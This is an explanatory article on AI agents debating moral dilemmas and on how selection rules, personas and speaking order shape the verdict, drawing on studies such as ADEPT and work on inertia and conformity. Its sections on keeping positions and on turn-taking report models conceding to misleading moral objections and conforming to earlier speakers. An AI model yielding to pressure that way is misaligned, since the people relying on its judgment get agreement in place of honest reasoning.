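# How AI agents can argue about a moral dilemma and have a procedure pick the winner

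## Moral dilemmas, arguing agents and the ways to pick a winner

A moral dilemma is a choice in which moral reasons support incompatible options, so every option goes against some of them. Software can face such a choice, for instance when a home monitoring system detects signs that one of the people it serves is breaking the law. One way to handle these cases is to have several AI agents argue about them. An agent here is an AI system, now usually a language model with instructions, that makes arguments and responds to those of other agents. Each agent defends an option and attacks the reasons for the alternatives. A fixed procedure, called the selection rule, then picks one option based on the agents' arguments, votes or scores.

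Having AI agents argue about a moral dilemma draws on two lines of research, formal argumentation and debate between AI systems. Formal argumentation dates from the 1990s, mainly from a 1995 article by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, and studies which arguments can be accepted when some arguments attack others. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) applied it to moral disagreement among the people and institutions around a machine, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) still uses that design as a model. Debate between AI systems grew separately, after *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two agents argue in front of a human judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) traces the experiments that followed from 2022 on. The research has grown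 quickly since then. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of debate among language models, counts 14 papers from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, although its search stopped in July of that year. Some of this work, such as *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), deals with moral questions directly.

### What makes a choice a dilemma

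Philosophers often use the word "dilemma" more strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines it as a situation in which a person ought to do each of two things and can do either, but not both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other. Plato's best-known example doesn't meet that condition. Someone has borrowed a weapon, and the owner, who is no longer in his right mind, wants it back. Returning what one owes matters, but keeping people from harm matters more, so the borrower should not return the weapon.

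Sartre's example is harder. A student wants to join the fight against the Germans, who killed his brother in 1940, but his mother lives with him and he is her only consolation. The conflict is epistemic if one of these duties outweighs the other but he cannot tell which, because he cannot foresee how useful he would be as a soldier. If neither duty outweighs the other, the conflict is ontological, and philosophers dispute whether ontological conflicts exist. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory does not allow them.

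The wider definition suits a machine better, since its designers will seldom know in advance which sort of conflict it will meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons why they can't avoid the problem by ranking moral principles once and for all and letting the higher one win. First, for most pairs of principles, which one matters more depends on the case. Preventing harm beats keeping a promise in Plato's case, but a very important promise can outweigh a mild harm. Second, a ranking is useless when the same principle supports both options. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother decide which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. She has the same reason to save each child.

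Dilemmas also lead to contradictions in a program that reasons in classical logic. Suppose the program ought to do A and ought to do B, but cannot do both. Most logics of obligation accept a principle by which it then ought to do A and B together. If "ought" implies "can", it can do both, which contradicts the assumption. In classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so the program could then derive any conclusion. Designers have to give up one of those steps or choose a formalism that tolerates conflict.

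*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) uses a formalism that allows several sets of conclusions at once, each internally consistent. A dilemma appears as a clash between obligations in different sets. Two rules can clash without creating a dilemma, because a permission may make an exception to one of them and so remove the clash. Disagreements among the parties aren't always dilemmas either. For example, two people can disagree about whether a remark counts as blasphemy, which is a dispute about the nature of the case. It becomes a dilemma if one concludes that someone should call the police and the other concludes that nobody should.

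### The smart home

The running example in the 2019 design is a family home with internal cameras and an air conditioning system that checks the air for dangers such as carbon monoxide. Liao and colleagues credit the case to Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues, whose paper *Cake, death, and trolleys* argues that some dilemmas can serve as benchmarks for ethical decision-making by machines. The system detects clear signs of marijuana in a teenager's room, checks the local law and finds that possession is illegal. It can do nothing, tell the parents and leave the matter to them, or tell both the parents and the police.

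Three stakeholders have a say. A stakeholder is a person or body that the decision affects, and whose views an agent may represent.

- The family holds that smoking marijuana is bad behaviour in a child, that parents should hear about bad behaviour, and that once they have heard, the police should stay out of it. The teenager adds a claim: if the smoking is for a medical purpose, nobody should infer that it is illegal.
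- The manufacturer wants to do good to its customers and to obey the law. It would therefore not report customers to the police unless the law requires it.
- Under the law, a minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, and illegal behaviour is a matter for the police.

An observation that the smoking is recreational counts against the teenager's claim. Liao and colleagues build five arguments from this material, and some of them attack one another. The manufacturer's view depends on how one reads the law, because it includes the words "unless the law requires it". No norm on the list directly supports doing nothing. The manufacturer's norm comes closest, but only because it is a reason against reporting.

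Some selection rules need only reasons like these. Others need numbers for how strongly each stakeholder favours each option. The 2019 text does not supply them, so the scores and weights in this table are invented for illustration. Scores run from 0 (worst) to 10 (best).

| Stakeholder | Weight | Do nothing | Tell the parents | Tell the parents and the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 0.35 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
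| Manufacturer | 0.20 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Law | 0.45 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The scores follow the norms loosely. The family gives silence a 4 because it lets bad behaviour pass but keeps the police away. The manufacturer likes silence best but accepts a message to the parents, who are also its customers. Under the law, telling the parents is a partial response.

A weight is the share of influence that a selection rule gives to an agent or to the view it represents. The three weights add up to 1, and the law has the largest, though not more than half. Multiplying scores by weights assumes that a 10 from the family means as much as a 10 from the law. A rule that uses only the order in which each stakeholder ranks the options does not need this assumption.

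### The parts of a system

Every system of this kind has agents, positions, an exchange of arguments, a selection rule and an output. Motger and colleagues group much the same elements under participants, interaction and agreement. They count something as a debate only if at least two AI agents work on the same task and can oppose one another over several rounds, which excludes a single model that criticises its own draft.

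The agents do not have to be language models. In the Jiminy design, each stakeholder has an "avatar", a set of formal rules that the stakeholder supplies beforehand, because families and legislators cannot be on call whenever a smart home has to make a decision. Each agent defends a position, which is an option together with the reasons for it. Some designers assign positions in advance, for example by having one agent argue that a news item is fake and another argue that it is genuine. Others let each agent form its own position.

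*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes a common sequence for the exchange. Each agent first answers the question alone and gives its reasoning. In every later round, it receives the question again with the other agents' responses from the previous round, and writes a new response that takes them into account. After the last round there is still one response per agent, and these may differ, so the system needs a separate rule for selecting the winner. A designer can change this rule without changing the rest of the system.

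The output is the chosen option, with or without an explanation. In the Jiminy design, the home receives both a recommendation and the arguments that support it. Liao and colleagues insist on this in the 2023 article because stakeholders may not know what the others contributed, and they could not tell from the recommendation alone why it was made.

### Four families of selection rule

Some rules use only the structure of the arguments and ignore how eloquently they are put. A program draws an argument graph, a diagram whose points are arguments and whose arrows show which argument attacks which. It accepts an argument only if it rejects everything that attacks it. If A attacks B, B attacks C and nothing attacks A, the program accepts A, rejects B, and accepts C because C's only attacker has been rejected. However, a graph may support two rival answers equally well. Liao and colleagues concede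 this weakness and point out that voting methods share it.

A judge is a model or person that reads the arguments, defends no position and decides which side did better. Judges can consider things that the arrows in a graph don't show, such as whether an analogy is good, but they can also be swayed by things that should not count.

In a vote, each agent names the option it favours after the exchange, or scores all the options. The rule then adds up the votes or scores, with equal or unequal weights. The arguments affect the result only if they change an agent's choice or scores.

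Bargaining looks for an option that every party prefers to the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. A party can give way on issues it cares little about in return for getting its way on issues it cares about a lot. A related idea from philosophy is the moral parliament, in which delegates represent moral theories instead of people.

Some of these families are much more common than others. Motger and colleagues examined 141 papers containing 151 distinct approaches, of which only 97 formalise and implement a way of reaching the result. Of those 97, 46.4% use a majority vote, 20.6% require consensus and 13.4% have a judge evaluate the arguments. Another 10.3% use scoring, 5.2% use weighted votes and 4.1% average numerical answers. Consensus here means that the agents keep talking until they all give the same answer, usually with a cap on the number of rounds.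 It is in effect a vote that must be unanimous, and the agents may never reach unanimity on a real dilemma.

The 13.4% understates the role of judges. A judge makes the final decision in 39.1% of all 151 approaches, but many papers do not explain how the judge decides, and in at least one system a committee of judges takes a majority vote. Bargaining hardly appears. The closest example is a negotiation between agents with different cultural backgrounds, which ends in a Nash equilibrium, where no party gains by changing only its own choice. Rules based on argument graphs are also almost absent from these figures, presumably because the survey covers debates in natural language and its search was for papers on language models or AI agents.

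The popularity of majority voting should count for very little when the question is moral. Most of the surveyed work concerns general knowledge, mathematics and other formal reasoning, where answers can be checked, and ethics is grouped with politics and the social sciences in one of seven subject areas. Motger and colleagues attribute the field's standard design, including voting, more to convention than to systematic comparison. Liao and colleagues, who were working on a moral question, ruled out a majority poll at the start because they wanted the decision to take in the stakeholders' reasons, which a yes or no from each would not convey.

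### Three standards for a sound procedure

People who call such a procedure sound may mean that it is consistent, accurate or acceptable. It is consistent if its verdicts are free of contradiction and don't depend on irrelevant features, such as the order in which the options appear. It is accurate if it tends to choose the morally correct option, where there is one. It is acceptable if the losers have good reason to accept the procedure and its result.

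A program can easily be consistent without being accurate. If it always returns borrowed goods on demand, it never contradicts itself, and it gives the same answer however the options are ordered. But it gets Plato's example wrong, because it would return a borrowed weapon to a man who has lost his mind.

A procedure can be accurate and still be unacceptable. Suppose the manufacturer alone decides how the smart home will treat every moral question, and its engineers happen to get every case right. The family would still have reason to complain, because nobody asked them and they cannot tell the engineers' good judgement from good luck. Liao and colleagues hold that no single stakeholder should define what is moral for a machine, because the rules would then favour that stakeholder and underplay everyone else's interests. This objection does not apply if the engineers really are always right,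 but showing that they are would take an independent test of moral correctness, which the family does not have.

A procedure can also be acceptable without being consistent. A rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers might toss a coin. Both have the same chance and neither has a better claim, so it is hard to see how either could object to the method. Yet a second toss might save the other person, although nothing about the two has changed. Accuracy cannot settle the choice either, since few people would say the rescuer does wrong, whichever stranger she saves. It would help even less in an ontological conflict, if any exist, because no option there is correct, so nobody could measure how often a procedure finds the correct one.

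## Giving each agent a moral position

A designer can give an agent a position to defend by instructing it to reason from a moral theory, giving it a stakeholder's written norms, or describing a person for it to play. The designer can also use several different models and have each one answer without an assigned position.

### Moral theories

Each agent receives a short definition of a moral theory and an instruction to reason only from it. A utilitarian agent looks for the act with the best consequences for everyone affected. A Kantian agent asks whether everyone could act on the same principle, and whether the act treats anyone merely as a means. Each agent then gives a verdict, with reasons drawn from its theory. According to 2024 experiments cited in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), models can follow such instructions for utilitarianism and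 deontology, the family of duty-based theories that includes Kant's.

Language models do not follow all moral theories equally well. *MoReBench* (2025) tested models on 150 dilemmas, 30 for each of five theories. Experts in moral philosophy wrote a weighted checklist for each dilemma from the standpoint of the theory alone, and a language model graded the reasoning against it. The average score was 65.9 for Kantian ethics, 64.8 for utilitarianism, 58.0 for virtue ethics and 56.7 for contractarianism, which derives moral rules from what each party gains by cooperating. The differences between individual models were far larger. On virtue ethics, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9 and Qwen3-235B scored 74.7. Newer models have replaced these, so the unevenness matters more than the exact scores. If a model argues well as a Kantian and badly as a contractarian, the contractarian side may lose because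 of the model's skill rather than the theory's merits.

A model's prior view can also affect how persuasively it argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) put each scenario to a model five times and took the most common answer as its prior view. The models were more persuasive when defending that view than when defending the opposite one.

### Written norms

In the Jiminy design, the input is a document that lists each norm with the values it serves. For example, the parents' norm against involving the police serves autonomy, and the law's norm in favour of involving them serves legality. The avatar combines the norms with sensor data to produce an argument that anyone can trace back to the document. The avatar can't depart from its norms during a debate.

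This approach fails when the document is incomplete or badly written. Laws are already written down, but manufacturers and families would have to write their own norms, and Liao and colleagues leave open what form these should take. They also assume that a stakeholder's values stay the same for as long as the system runs, which may not hold for a family with a teenager. They don't solve the problem of timing either, since a stakeholder who writes last can read everyone else's norms and tailor its own to beat them.

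An avatar can also hide disagreement among the people it represents. The parents and the teenager may want different outcomes, but they share one avatar because the family's document contains both the parents' norms and the teenager's claim about medical use.

### Personas

A persona describes a person by traits such as age, job, politics and character. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, created 500 personas and ran them on four models. The agents judged 131 everyday conflicts from an online forum that had divided human raters. Each agent rated who was more to blame on a scale from 1 (the poster) to 5 (the other people). Pairs that disagreed then debated for up to five rounds.

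Politics and personality affected the initial ratings most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least, and authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most. But with three of the four models, every group's average was below 3, the neutral point, as it was with no persona. The personas changed how much blame the author got but rarely changed who got most of it. A panel of such agents could argue at length about how serious a wrong was while agreeing on who committed it.

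### Different models

The last method gives each model only the dilemma and lets it reach its own verdict. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* does this with different models. No agent has to argue against its leanings, but nobody chooses which views are represented. Three models might all favour telling the parents, leaving no one to argue for the law.

A model's "own view" also depends on how one asks for it. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) changed how everyday dilemmas were presented while keeping the conflict the same. Four models' verdicts mostly stayed the same after small edits to the wording, but often changed when the story was told from another person's point of view. Changes to the answer format and instructions reversed even more verdicts. Using models from different companies does not guarantee different opinions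 either. *More Is Not More* (2026) describes how training on human preferences narrows what models produce, and how this narrowing compounds across providers.

### The ADEPT debates

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) used a panel of personas representing both moral theories and stakeholders. Its system, ADEPT (AI Deliberative Ethics Protocol Toolkit), ran every persona on the same model, OpenAI's o3. Each persona had a file listing its guiding principle, typical questions, decision criteria and "forbidden moves". For example, the deontologist could not justify harm by its overall benefits.

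The case concerns a health system in England that expects 58 adults to need a ventilator within 72 hours and has 32 machines. The panel had to recommend one of four rules, all of which use a score for each patient's chance of survival:

- **Dynamic prognosis** gives ventilators to the patients with the best scores and reassesses them every 48 hours. If a patient deteriorates past a set threshold, someone else can get the machine.
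- **The weighted lottery** ranks patients by score and draws lots only when two or more tie for the last ventilator. People from the most deprived areas and front-line health staff get an extra ticket.
- **One-shot allocation** uses the first score and forbids taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.
- **The essential-worker rule** works like dynamic prognosis but adds a point for front-line health and infrastructure workers.

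Zohny held two debates with six personas each. In the second, a deontologist and a legal arbiter replaced the Catholic bioethicist and care ethicist from the first. The personas made opening statements, rebutted one another and then voted by secret ballot.

| Persona | Vote in debate 1 | Vote in debate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Weighted lottery | Weighted lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Dynamic prognosis | Weighted lottery |
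| Consequentialist | Dynamic prognosis | Weighted lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Weighted lottery | One-shot allocation |
| Catholic bioethicist | Weighted lottery | Not on the panel |
| Care ethicist | Weighted lottery | Not on the panel |
| Deontologist | Not on the panel | One-shot allocation |
| Legal arbiter | Not on the panel | Weighted lottery |

The lottery won by four votes to two both times, but for different reasons. In the first debate, the disability-rights advocate argued that survival scores penalise disabled patients, and called the lottery the least damaging option because nobody would lose a ventilator to another patient. The Catholic bioethicist objected that taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another uses the first patient's death as a means. The care ethicist worried about trust between families and staff, and the virtue ethicist liked that the lottery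 was open about luck. On the other side, the consequentialist estimated that dynamic prognosis would save six to nine more people than a fixed allocation, and the nurse wanted to be able to move ventilators away from patients whom treatment could no longer help.

The second debate focused more on law and duty. The legal arbiter argued that no English authority supports withdrawing treatment solely to give it to someone else, and that doing so might breach the right to life. The nurse now emphasised that staff should not have to remove a ventilator from a patient who was benefiting. The consequentialist concluded that lawsuits, staff trauma and reduced public trust outweighed a loss of less than 2% of survivors. The deontologist rejected the lottery because its extra tickets deny patients equal respect. The virtue ethicist also voted for one-shot allocation, arguing that connecting a ventilator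 creates a commitment to the patient.

The winning rule is called a "weighted lottery", but the survival ranking decides everything except a tie for the last machine. The rule's text does not mention withdrawal, yet its supporters in both debates treated it as forbidding withdrawal for another patient's benefit, so they may have voted for a rule they had partly made up.

According to the abstract, the new membership changed the final positions of all four continuing personas, but the ballots show only three changes, by the nurse, the consequentialist and the virtue ethicist. The disability-rights advocate voted for the lottery both times.

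The two debates show that a persona's file does not fix its vote, since the same file led to different votes, and that the same result can rest on different supporters and reasons. They don't show that the new members caused the changes. Zohny ran each panel once, at a setting that leaves some randomness in the model's answers, so the nurse might have switched in a rerun with the original panel. Zohny also replaced two members at once, so we can't separate the lawyer's influence from the deontologist's. A proper test would run each panel many times and replace one member at a time. The same option won both debates, which may have less to do with the arguments than with o3. Zohny suggests that the model itself may lean towards options that look fair and uncontroversial.

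### Keeping a position under challenge

An agent that changes its vote may be reasoning well. A consequentialist, for example, should reconsider when it hears of a consequence it had left out. But in ADEPT, the consequentialist never explained where its new figures came from, and Zohny describes its reasoning as "adaptively convenient".

Some evidence suggests that models give way to bad moral objections as readily as to good ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) tested both kinds of objection on factual and moral questions. The models could distinguish valid corrections from misleading pressure on factual questions, but could not do so at all on moral ones. The experiment covered moral judgments in general, not assigned roles, but an agent playing a Kantian probably has the same weakness. If so, an observer can infer very little about the quality of an objection from the agent's concession.

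How firmly an agent holds its view depends heavily on the model. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) gave a questionnaire on moral values to 15 models while they played various characters. How steady a model's answers were within one character varied more than tenfold, and model family explained almost all of the difference. The models differed much less in how much their answers changed between characters.

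Some positions are also harder to keep than others. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that agents running on DeepSeek-R1 gave similar scores whatever their political persona. Neutral agents running on Gemma often took a side, and were sometimes more extreme than the partisans. Republican agents shifted more than Democratic ones, which may reflect a lean in the underlying models. The same could happen in the smart home. If the model leans towards privacy, the agent arguing for the law may give way, and the transcript would then make the legal case look weaker than it is.

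*When Roles Fail* (2026) cites training methods that reduce persona inconsistency by more than 55%, but these methods address gradual drift in open-ended conversation. It is unclear how well they work for an advocate whose position is under attack.

### Several personas on one model

Even if every agent keeps to its role, agents with different roles may judge a dilemma in much the same way. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and gave them the 131 dilemmas that Liu and colleagues had used. A persona's political ideology explained no more than 0.5% of the variation in moral ratings in any of the eight models. With the smallest Qwen model, all the personas agreed on the rating for 17 of the dilemmas.

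This seems to contradict the finding that politics was among the strongest influences. The two studies used different models, but both results could hold even for a single model, because group averages can differ reliably in a large sample while the groups overlap almost completely. The overlap matters more on a panel of six, where two members with opposed politics would hardly be more likely to disagree than two with the same politics.

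Variety is not always a good sign either. One role-play model, CoSER-Llama-8B, gave answers across most of the scale on the moral dilemmas, yet politics explained only 0.3% of the variation. Another role-play model produced very varied language when the personas introduced themselves in free text, but 83% of that variation came from differences between repeated samples of the same persona, so a panel using that model would sound almost as diverse if all its members had identical files.

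Xiao and colleagues tested mostly small, open models, and no general-purpose frontier model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. ADEPT's personas, which ran on a stronger model and had detailed files, did give reasons that differed in substance. For example, the deontologist objected to extra tickets, while the nurse was concerned for patients who were benefiting. It is unknown whether such differences would persist across repeated runs.

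Adding more detail to the personas may not help much. In *More Is Not More*, the gain in diversity from added detail levelled off early. Outside ethics, *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) built personas from the demographic details of 50 human participants, but the models still gave less varied answers than people did when the task called for different ones. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), also outside ethics, found that having personas mattered but that it hardly mattered which ones.

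### Who gets a seat

Choosing the panel is a moral decision that the designer makes before any argument starts. In the smart home example, the family, the manufacturer and the law each rank a different option first under the invented scores, so giving each one vote produces a three-way tie. If the teenager gets a separate agent, doing nothing presumably wins with two votes. If the local police get the extra agent instead, telling the police wins, even though the dilemma and the original three positions haven't changed. Splitting one view between two agents would have a similar effect, since that view would then have two votes.

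*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites Seth Baum's argument that methods for combining preferences cannot settle whose views count, how to measure them or how to aggregate them. The designer could hold a vote on whose views count, but would first have to decide who votes. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that Baum also regards the aggregation rule as a moral choice by the designer.

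Defenders of explicit panels can reply that no system avoids this choice. A single model also gives weight to some interests and neglects others, but its user can't look up which. With ADEPT, anyone can see that neither panel included a patient or a relative. Because Zohny published the code and the persona files, a critic can add one and run the debate again. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a debate's adjudicator. Its system, CHAL, makes the adjudicator's ethical framework an explicit setting, so researchers can vary it and study how the conclusions change.

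This is a good reply, but only the names and files are visible. If six personas run on one model and barely differ in substance, the membership list makes the panel's opinions look more varied than they are. That is arguably worse than using a single model without claiming a range of opinion. Visibility is also of little use to people who cannot change the panel. A family whose smart home comes with a fixed panel could read the list, notice that the teenager has no agent, and still be unable to add one.

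## What happens when the agents answer one another

Once every agent has a position, the designer must decide which agents see each other's arguments, and when. This choice can change the verdict even if the agents, the dilemma and the instructions stay the same.

### Answering at once or in turn

In the protocol described earlier, each agent answers alone and then responds to the others' answers. This protocol is simultaneous, meaning that no agent sees what the others are writing during a round. The exchange ends when all the answers match or the agents reach a maximum number of rounds.

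In a turn-taking, or round-robin, protocol, the agents speak one after another. The first sees only the dilemma, the second also sees the first agent's verdict and reasons, the third sees those of both earlier agents, and so on. If they still disagree at the end of the round, they start another, up to the same kind of limit on rounds.

Suppose the agents take turns, and the smart home's legal agent goes first and argues for telling the police. The family's agent reads that argument before writing its first answer, so the transcript may never show what the family's agent would have concluded alone, as it always does when the agents answer simultaneously.

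Some systems run the debate for a fixed number of rounds, even if the agents agree earlier, and then take a vote or ask each agent for a final view. Stopping at the first agreement takes less compute, but when agents take turns, it can end the debate after each has spoken once, before the first speaker has had to answer any objections.

### Which agents give way

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* compares the two protocols on the same dilemmas. Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen collected early 2025 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and kept the 1,000 that divided commenters most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated these for up to four rounds, mostly in pairs. A model could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The researchers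 told the models to put the correct verdict ahead of consensus and not to switch just to agree.

When the models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 rarely revised its verdict. It did so on 3.1% of the dilemmas against Claude and on 0.6%, or six dilemmas, against Gemini. Claude revised 28.2% against GPT-4.1 and 34.1% against Gemini, and Gemini revised 33.3% against Claude and 41.2% against GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first on 464 dilemmas and later agreed on 290 of them, so Gemini must have revised its verdict in nearly all of those 290.

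GPT-4.1's tendency to keep its first verdict mattered because the models' first answers differed. GPT-4.1 blamed only the other party in 79% to 85% of its first answers, compared with about 55% for Claude and about 51% for Gemini. After the debates with GPT-4.1, the agreed verdicts looked much like GPT-4.1's own. The effect was similar to giving GPT-4.1 a larger weight, although nobody had done so.

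GPT-4.1 became very compliant when the models took turns. Nearly 90% of its debates with Claude ended in agreement after one round when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% did when GPT-4.1 spoke first. The two agreed more often than that, 66.1% of the time, when neither could see the other's answer, so Claude may sometimes have objected to a verdict it would have reached by itself. Gemini was also compliant, and about 90% of the debates in which it spoke second ended in the first round.

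When all three models took turns, they reached consensus on virtually every dilemma, but the speaking order affected which verdict they agreed on. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of the verdicts blamed only the other party. Moving Claude to second removed this effect. GPT-4.1 also revised its verdicts much more often when it spoke right after Claude.

A debate can apparently affect an agent's answer before the agent has read anyone else's. Gemini blamed only the other party on about 27% of the dilemmas when it answered alone, but on about 51% in the first round of a simultaneous debate, before it saw any other answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen attribute the difference to the debate instructions. GPT-4.1 and Claude gave much the same answers in both settings.

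### Measuring inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted an equation to the debates to separate two tendencies. Inertia is an agent's tendency to repeat its own last verdict, and conformity is its tendency to choose a verdict that other agents have already given. Each possible verdict v gets a score:

S(v) = θ(v) + φ(v) + α·R(v) + γ₁·E(v) + γ₂·C(v)

θ(v) is how much the agent favours verdict v in general, and φ(v) is how much the particular dilemma favours it. R(v) is 1 if the agent gave verdict v in the previous round and 0 otherwise. E(v) counts how often v came up in earlier rounds. C(v) counts the agents that have already given v in the current round, which is always zero when everyone answers at once. The probability of choosing v is exp S(v) divided by the sum of exp S over all five verdicts. α therefore measures inertia, and the two γ terms measure conformity to earlier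 rounds and to earlier speakers in the same round.

Taking the exponential of each estimate turns it into a multiplier on the odds. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Model | Repeating its own last verdict | Each matching verdict in earlier rounds | Each matching verdict earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

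The smart home dilemma can illustrate these numbers, although they come from Reddit posts. Suppose GPT-4.1 is initially equally likely to favor telling only the parents or telling the police as well. If another agent has just argued for telling the police, the odds that GPT-4.1 picks that option rise from 1:1 to 9.2:1, a probability of about 90%. Now suppose both agents answer at once, and GPT-4.1 happens to choose telling only the parents while the other chooses telling the police. In the next round, GPT-4.1's own verdict has a weight of 8.31 and the other agent's has a weight of 1.30, so the probability that GPT-4.1 switches to telling the police is roughly one in seven.

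GPT-4.1 reads the other agent's reasons in both cases, but in only one has it already committed to a verdict. If the quality of the reasons decided its verdict, the order should matter far less than it does. The equation cannot detect good reasons anyway, because it counts only verdicts.

Adding terms for the interaction between inertia and conformity, or for differences between individual debates, generally makes the multipliers smaller, but the ranking of the models stays largely the same. All three models revised more verdicts when the prompt gave consensus and correctness equal importance, though GPT-4.1 still revised fewer than the others. The share of debates that ended without agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3% between GPT-4.1 and Gemini, but rose slightly between Claude and Gemini, from 11.5% to 12.9%. An agent that revises more often doesn't necessarily move towards its opponent.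 Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, changed its verdict most often and also failed to reach agreement most often.

The three main models came out in the first half of 2025 or earlier and do not reason at length before answering, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen caution that newer ones may behave differently. They also ran each debate only once. Their later runs with DeepSeek-V3.2 show a different pattern. DeepSeek had strong inertia, like GPT-4.1, but a verdict given earlier in the same round made it less likely to pick that verdict (a multiplier of about 0.5). A designer therefore can't assume that turn-taking makes agents compliant, and needs to test the models the system will use.

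### Whether the reasons converge too

Two agents can agree on a verdict for unrelated reasons. To check for this, Sachdeva and van Nuenen had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. They measured the similarity of two explanations by dividing the number of values they shared by the total number of distinct values across the two. If each explanation has five values and they share three, the score is 3/7, or 0.43.

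In simultaneous debates, similarity averaged between 0.42 and 0.48 when the models agreed on the verdict and between 0.27 and 0.32 when they disagreed. It also rose as the models resolved their disagreements. For Claude and Gemini, it rose from 0.27 to 0.43 in debates that reached consensus late, but only from 0.27 to 0.31 in debates that never reached it. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal liberty. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict, but when it did, it most often adopted empathy.

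This could be persuasion, with a shared value producing a shared verdict, but the numbers fit equally well if the shared verdict produces the shared values. A model that switches to blaming the other party must now justify that verdict, and justifications for the same verdict tend to mention the same values. Models that converged late ended up about as similar as models that agreed in general, as one would expect if the values came with the verdict. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by having an agent argue for a value without stating a verdict and seeing whether the other agent's verdict changed.

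The labels are also rough. A human annotator's labels for 100 explanations had an average similarity of 0.53 to Gemini 2.5 Flash's. But the contrast between agreement and disagreement still appeared when GPT-5 did the labelling.

### Why talk alone may leave beliefs where they were

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, agents' answers don't get better on average when they see one another's answers. The paper models an agent's belief as a tally of points for each possible answer. An agent with 3 points for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the correct answer with probability 3/5. Each time it sees another agent's answer, it adds a point to that answer.

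Suppose this agent hears one more argument, from an agent with the same beliefs. With probability 0.6 the argument supports the correct answer, and the tally becomes 4 to 2, a belief of 4/6. With probability 0.4 it supports the wrong one, and the tally becomes 3 to 3, a belief of 3/6. The average is

0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6,

which is where the agent started. The general proof is nearly as short. Let the agent have n points in total and a belief p in the correct answer, so that np of its points are for that answer. It now sees m answers, and each is correct with an average probability of p. The expected number of new points for the correct answer is mp, so the expected new belief is (np + mp)/(n + m) = p. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

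Beliefs can still change within an individual debate. If five such agents answer at once and each counts all five answers, including its own, they all end up with the same belief because they have seen the same answers. That belief could be anywhere between 3/10 and 8/10. The agents become more alike but, on average, no more accurate.

This makes a vote taken afterwards less likely to be correct. In the example, a majority of five independent agents is correct 68.3% of the time, but this falls to about 66.7% after one round of exchange, even though each agent's average belief is still 0.6. The exchange makes the agents more likely to err together, so their errors cancel out less often.

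The algebra holds for any option, correct or not, so it also applies to a moral dilemma that has no correct answer. If the smart home's agents all start with the same leaning towards telling the parents, this kind of discussion will not, on average, strengthen or weaken it. Choi and colleagues studied only agents that answer simultaneously, but the same calculation works for identical agents that speak in turn and all hear every answer, because each new answer is another draw from a shared tally.

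### What breaks the result

The proof requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it hears, including itself. This holds if all the agents start out identical and everyone hears everyone. It can fail if agents hear only some of the others. Choi and colleagues give the example of three agents in a line, where the middle one hears both ends but each end hears only the middle and itself. After one round their beliefs can differ, and the middle agent's belief may then not match the average of all three.

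It also fails for panels with different starting positions, which is the usual case in a moral debate. For example, two agents might have five points each, with four of the first agent's points and one of the second's in favour of calling the police. Each hears both answers. On average, the first agent's belief falls from 0.80 to 0.71 and the second's rises from 0.20 to 0.29. The two beliefs move closer together, but their average stays at 0.50. Choi and colleagues show that this holds whenever every agent has the same number of points and hears everyone. An agent with more points moves less and can pull the panel towards its own view, much as GPT-4.1 did with Gemini.

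The most controversial assumption is that every answer adds one point, however good the argument for it. Defenders of debate think sound arguments should count for more. If a correct argument is worth two points in the first example, the expected belief rises from 0.60 to about 0.63. If the misleading argument is worth two points instead, the expected belief falls to about 0.57. So the result allows for debate to help, but any improvement has to come either from good arguments having more influence than bad ones or from agents that know things the others don't.

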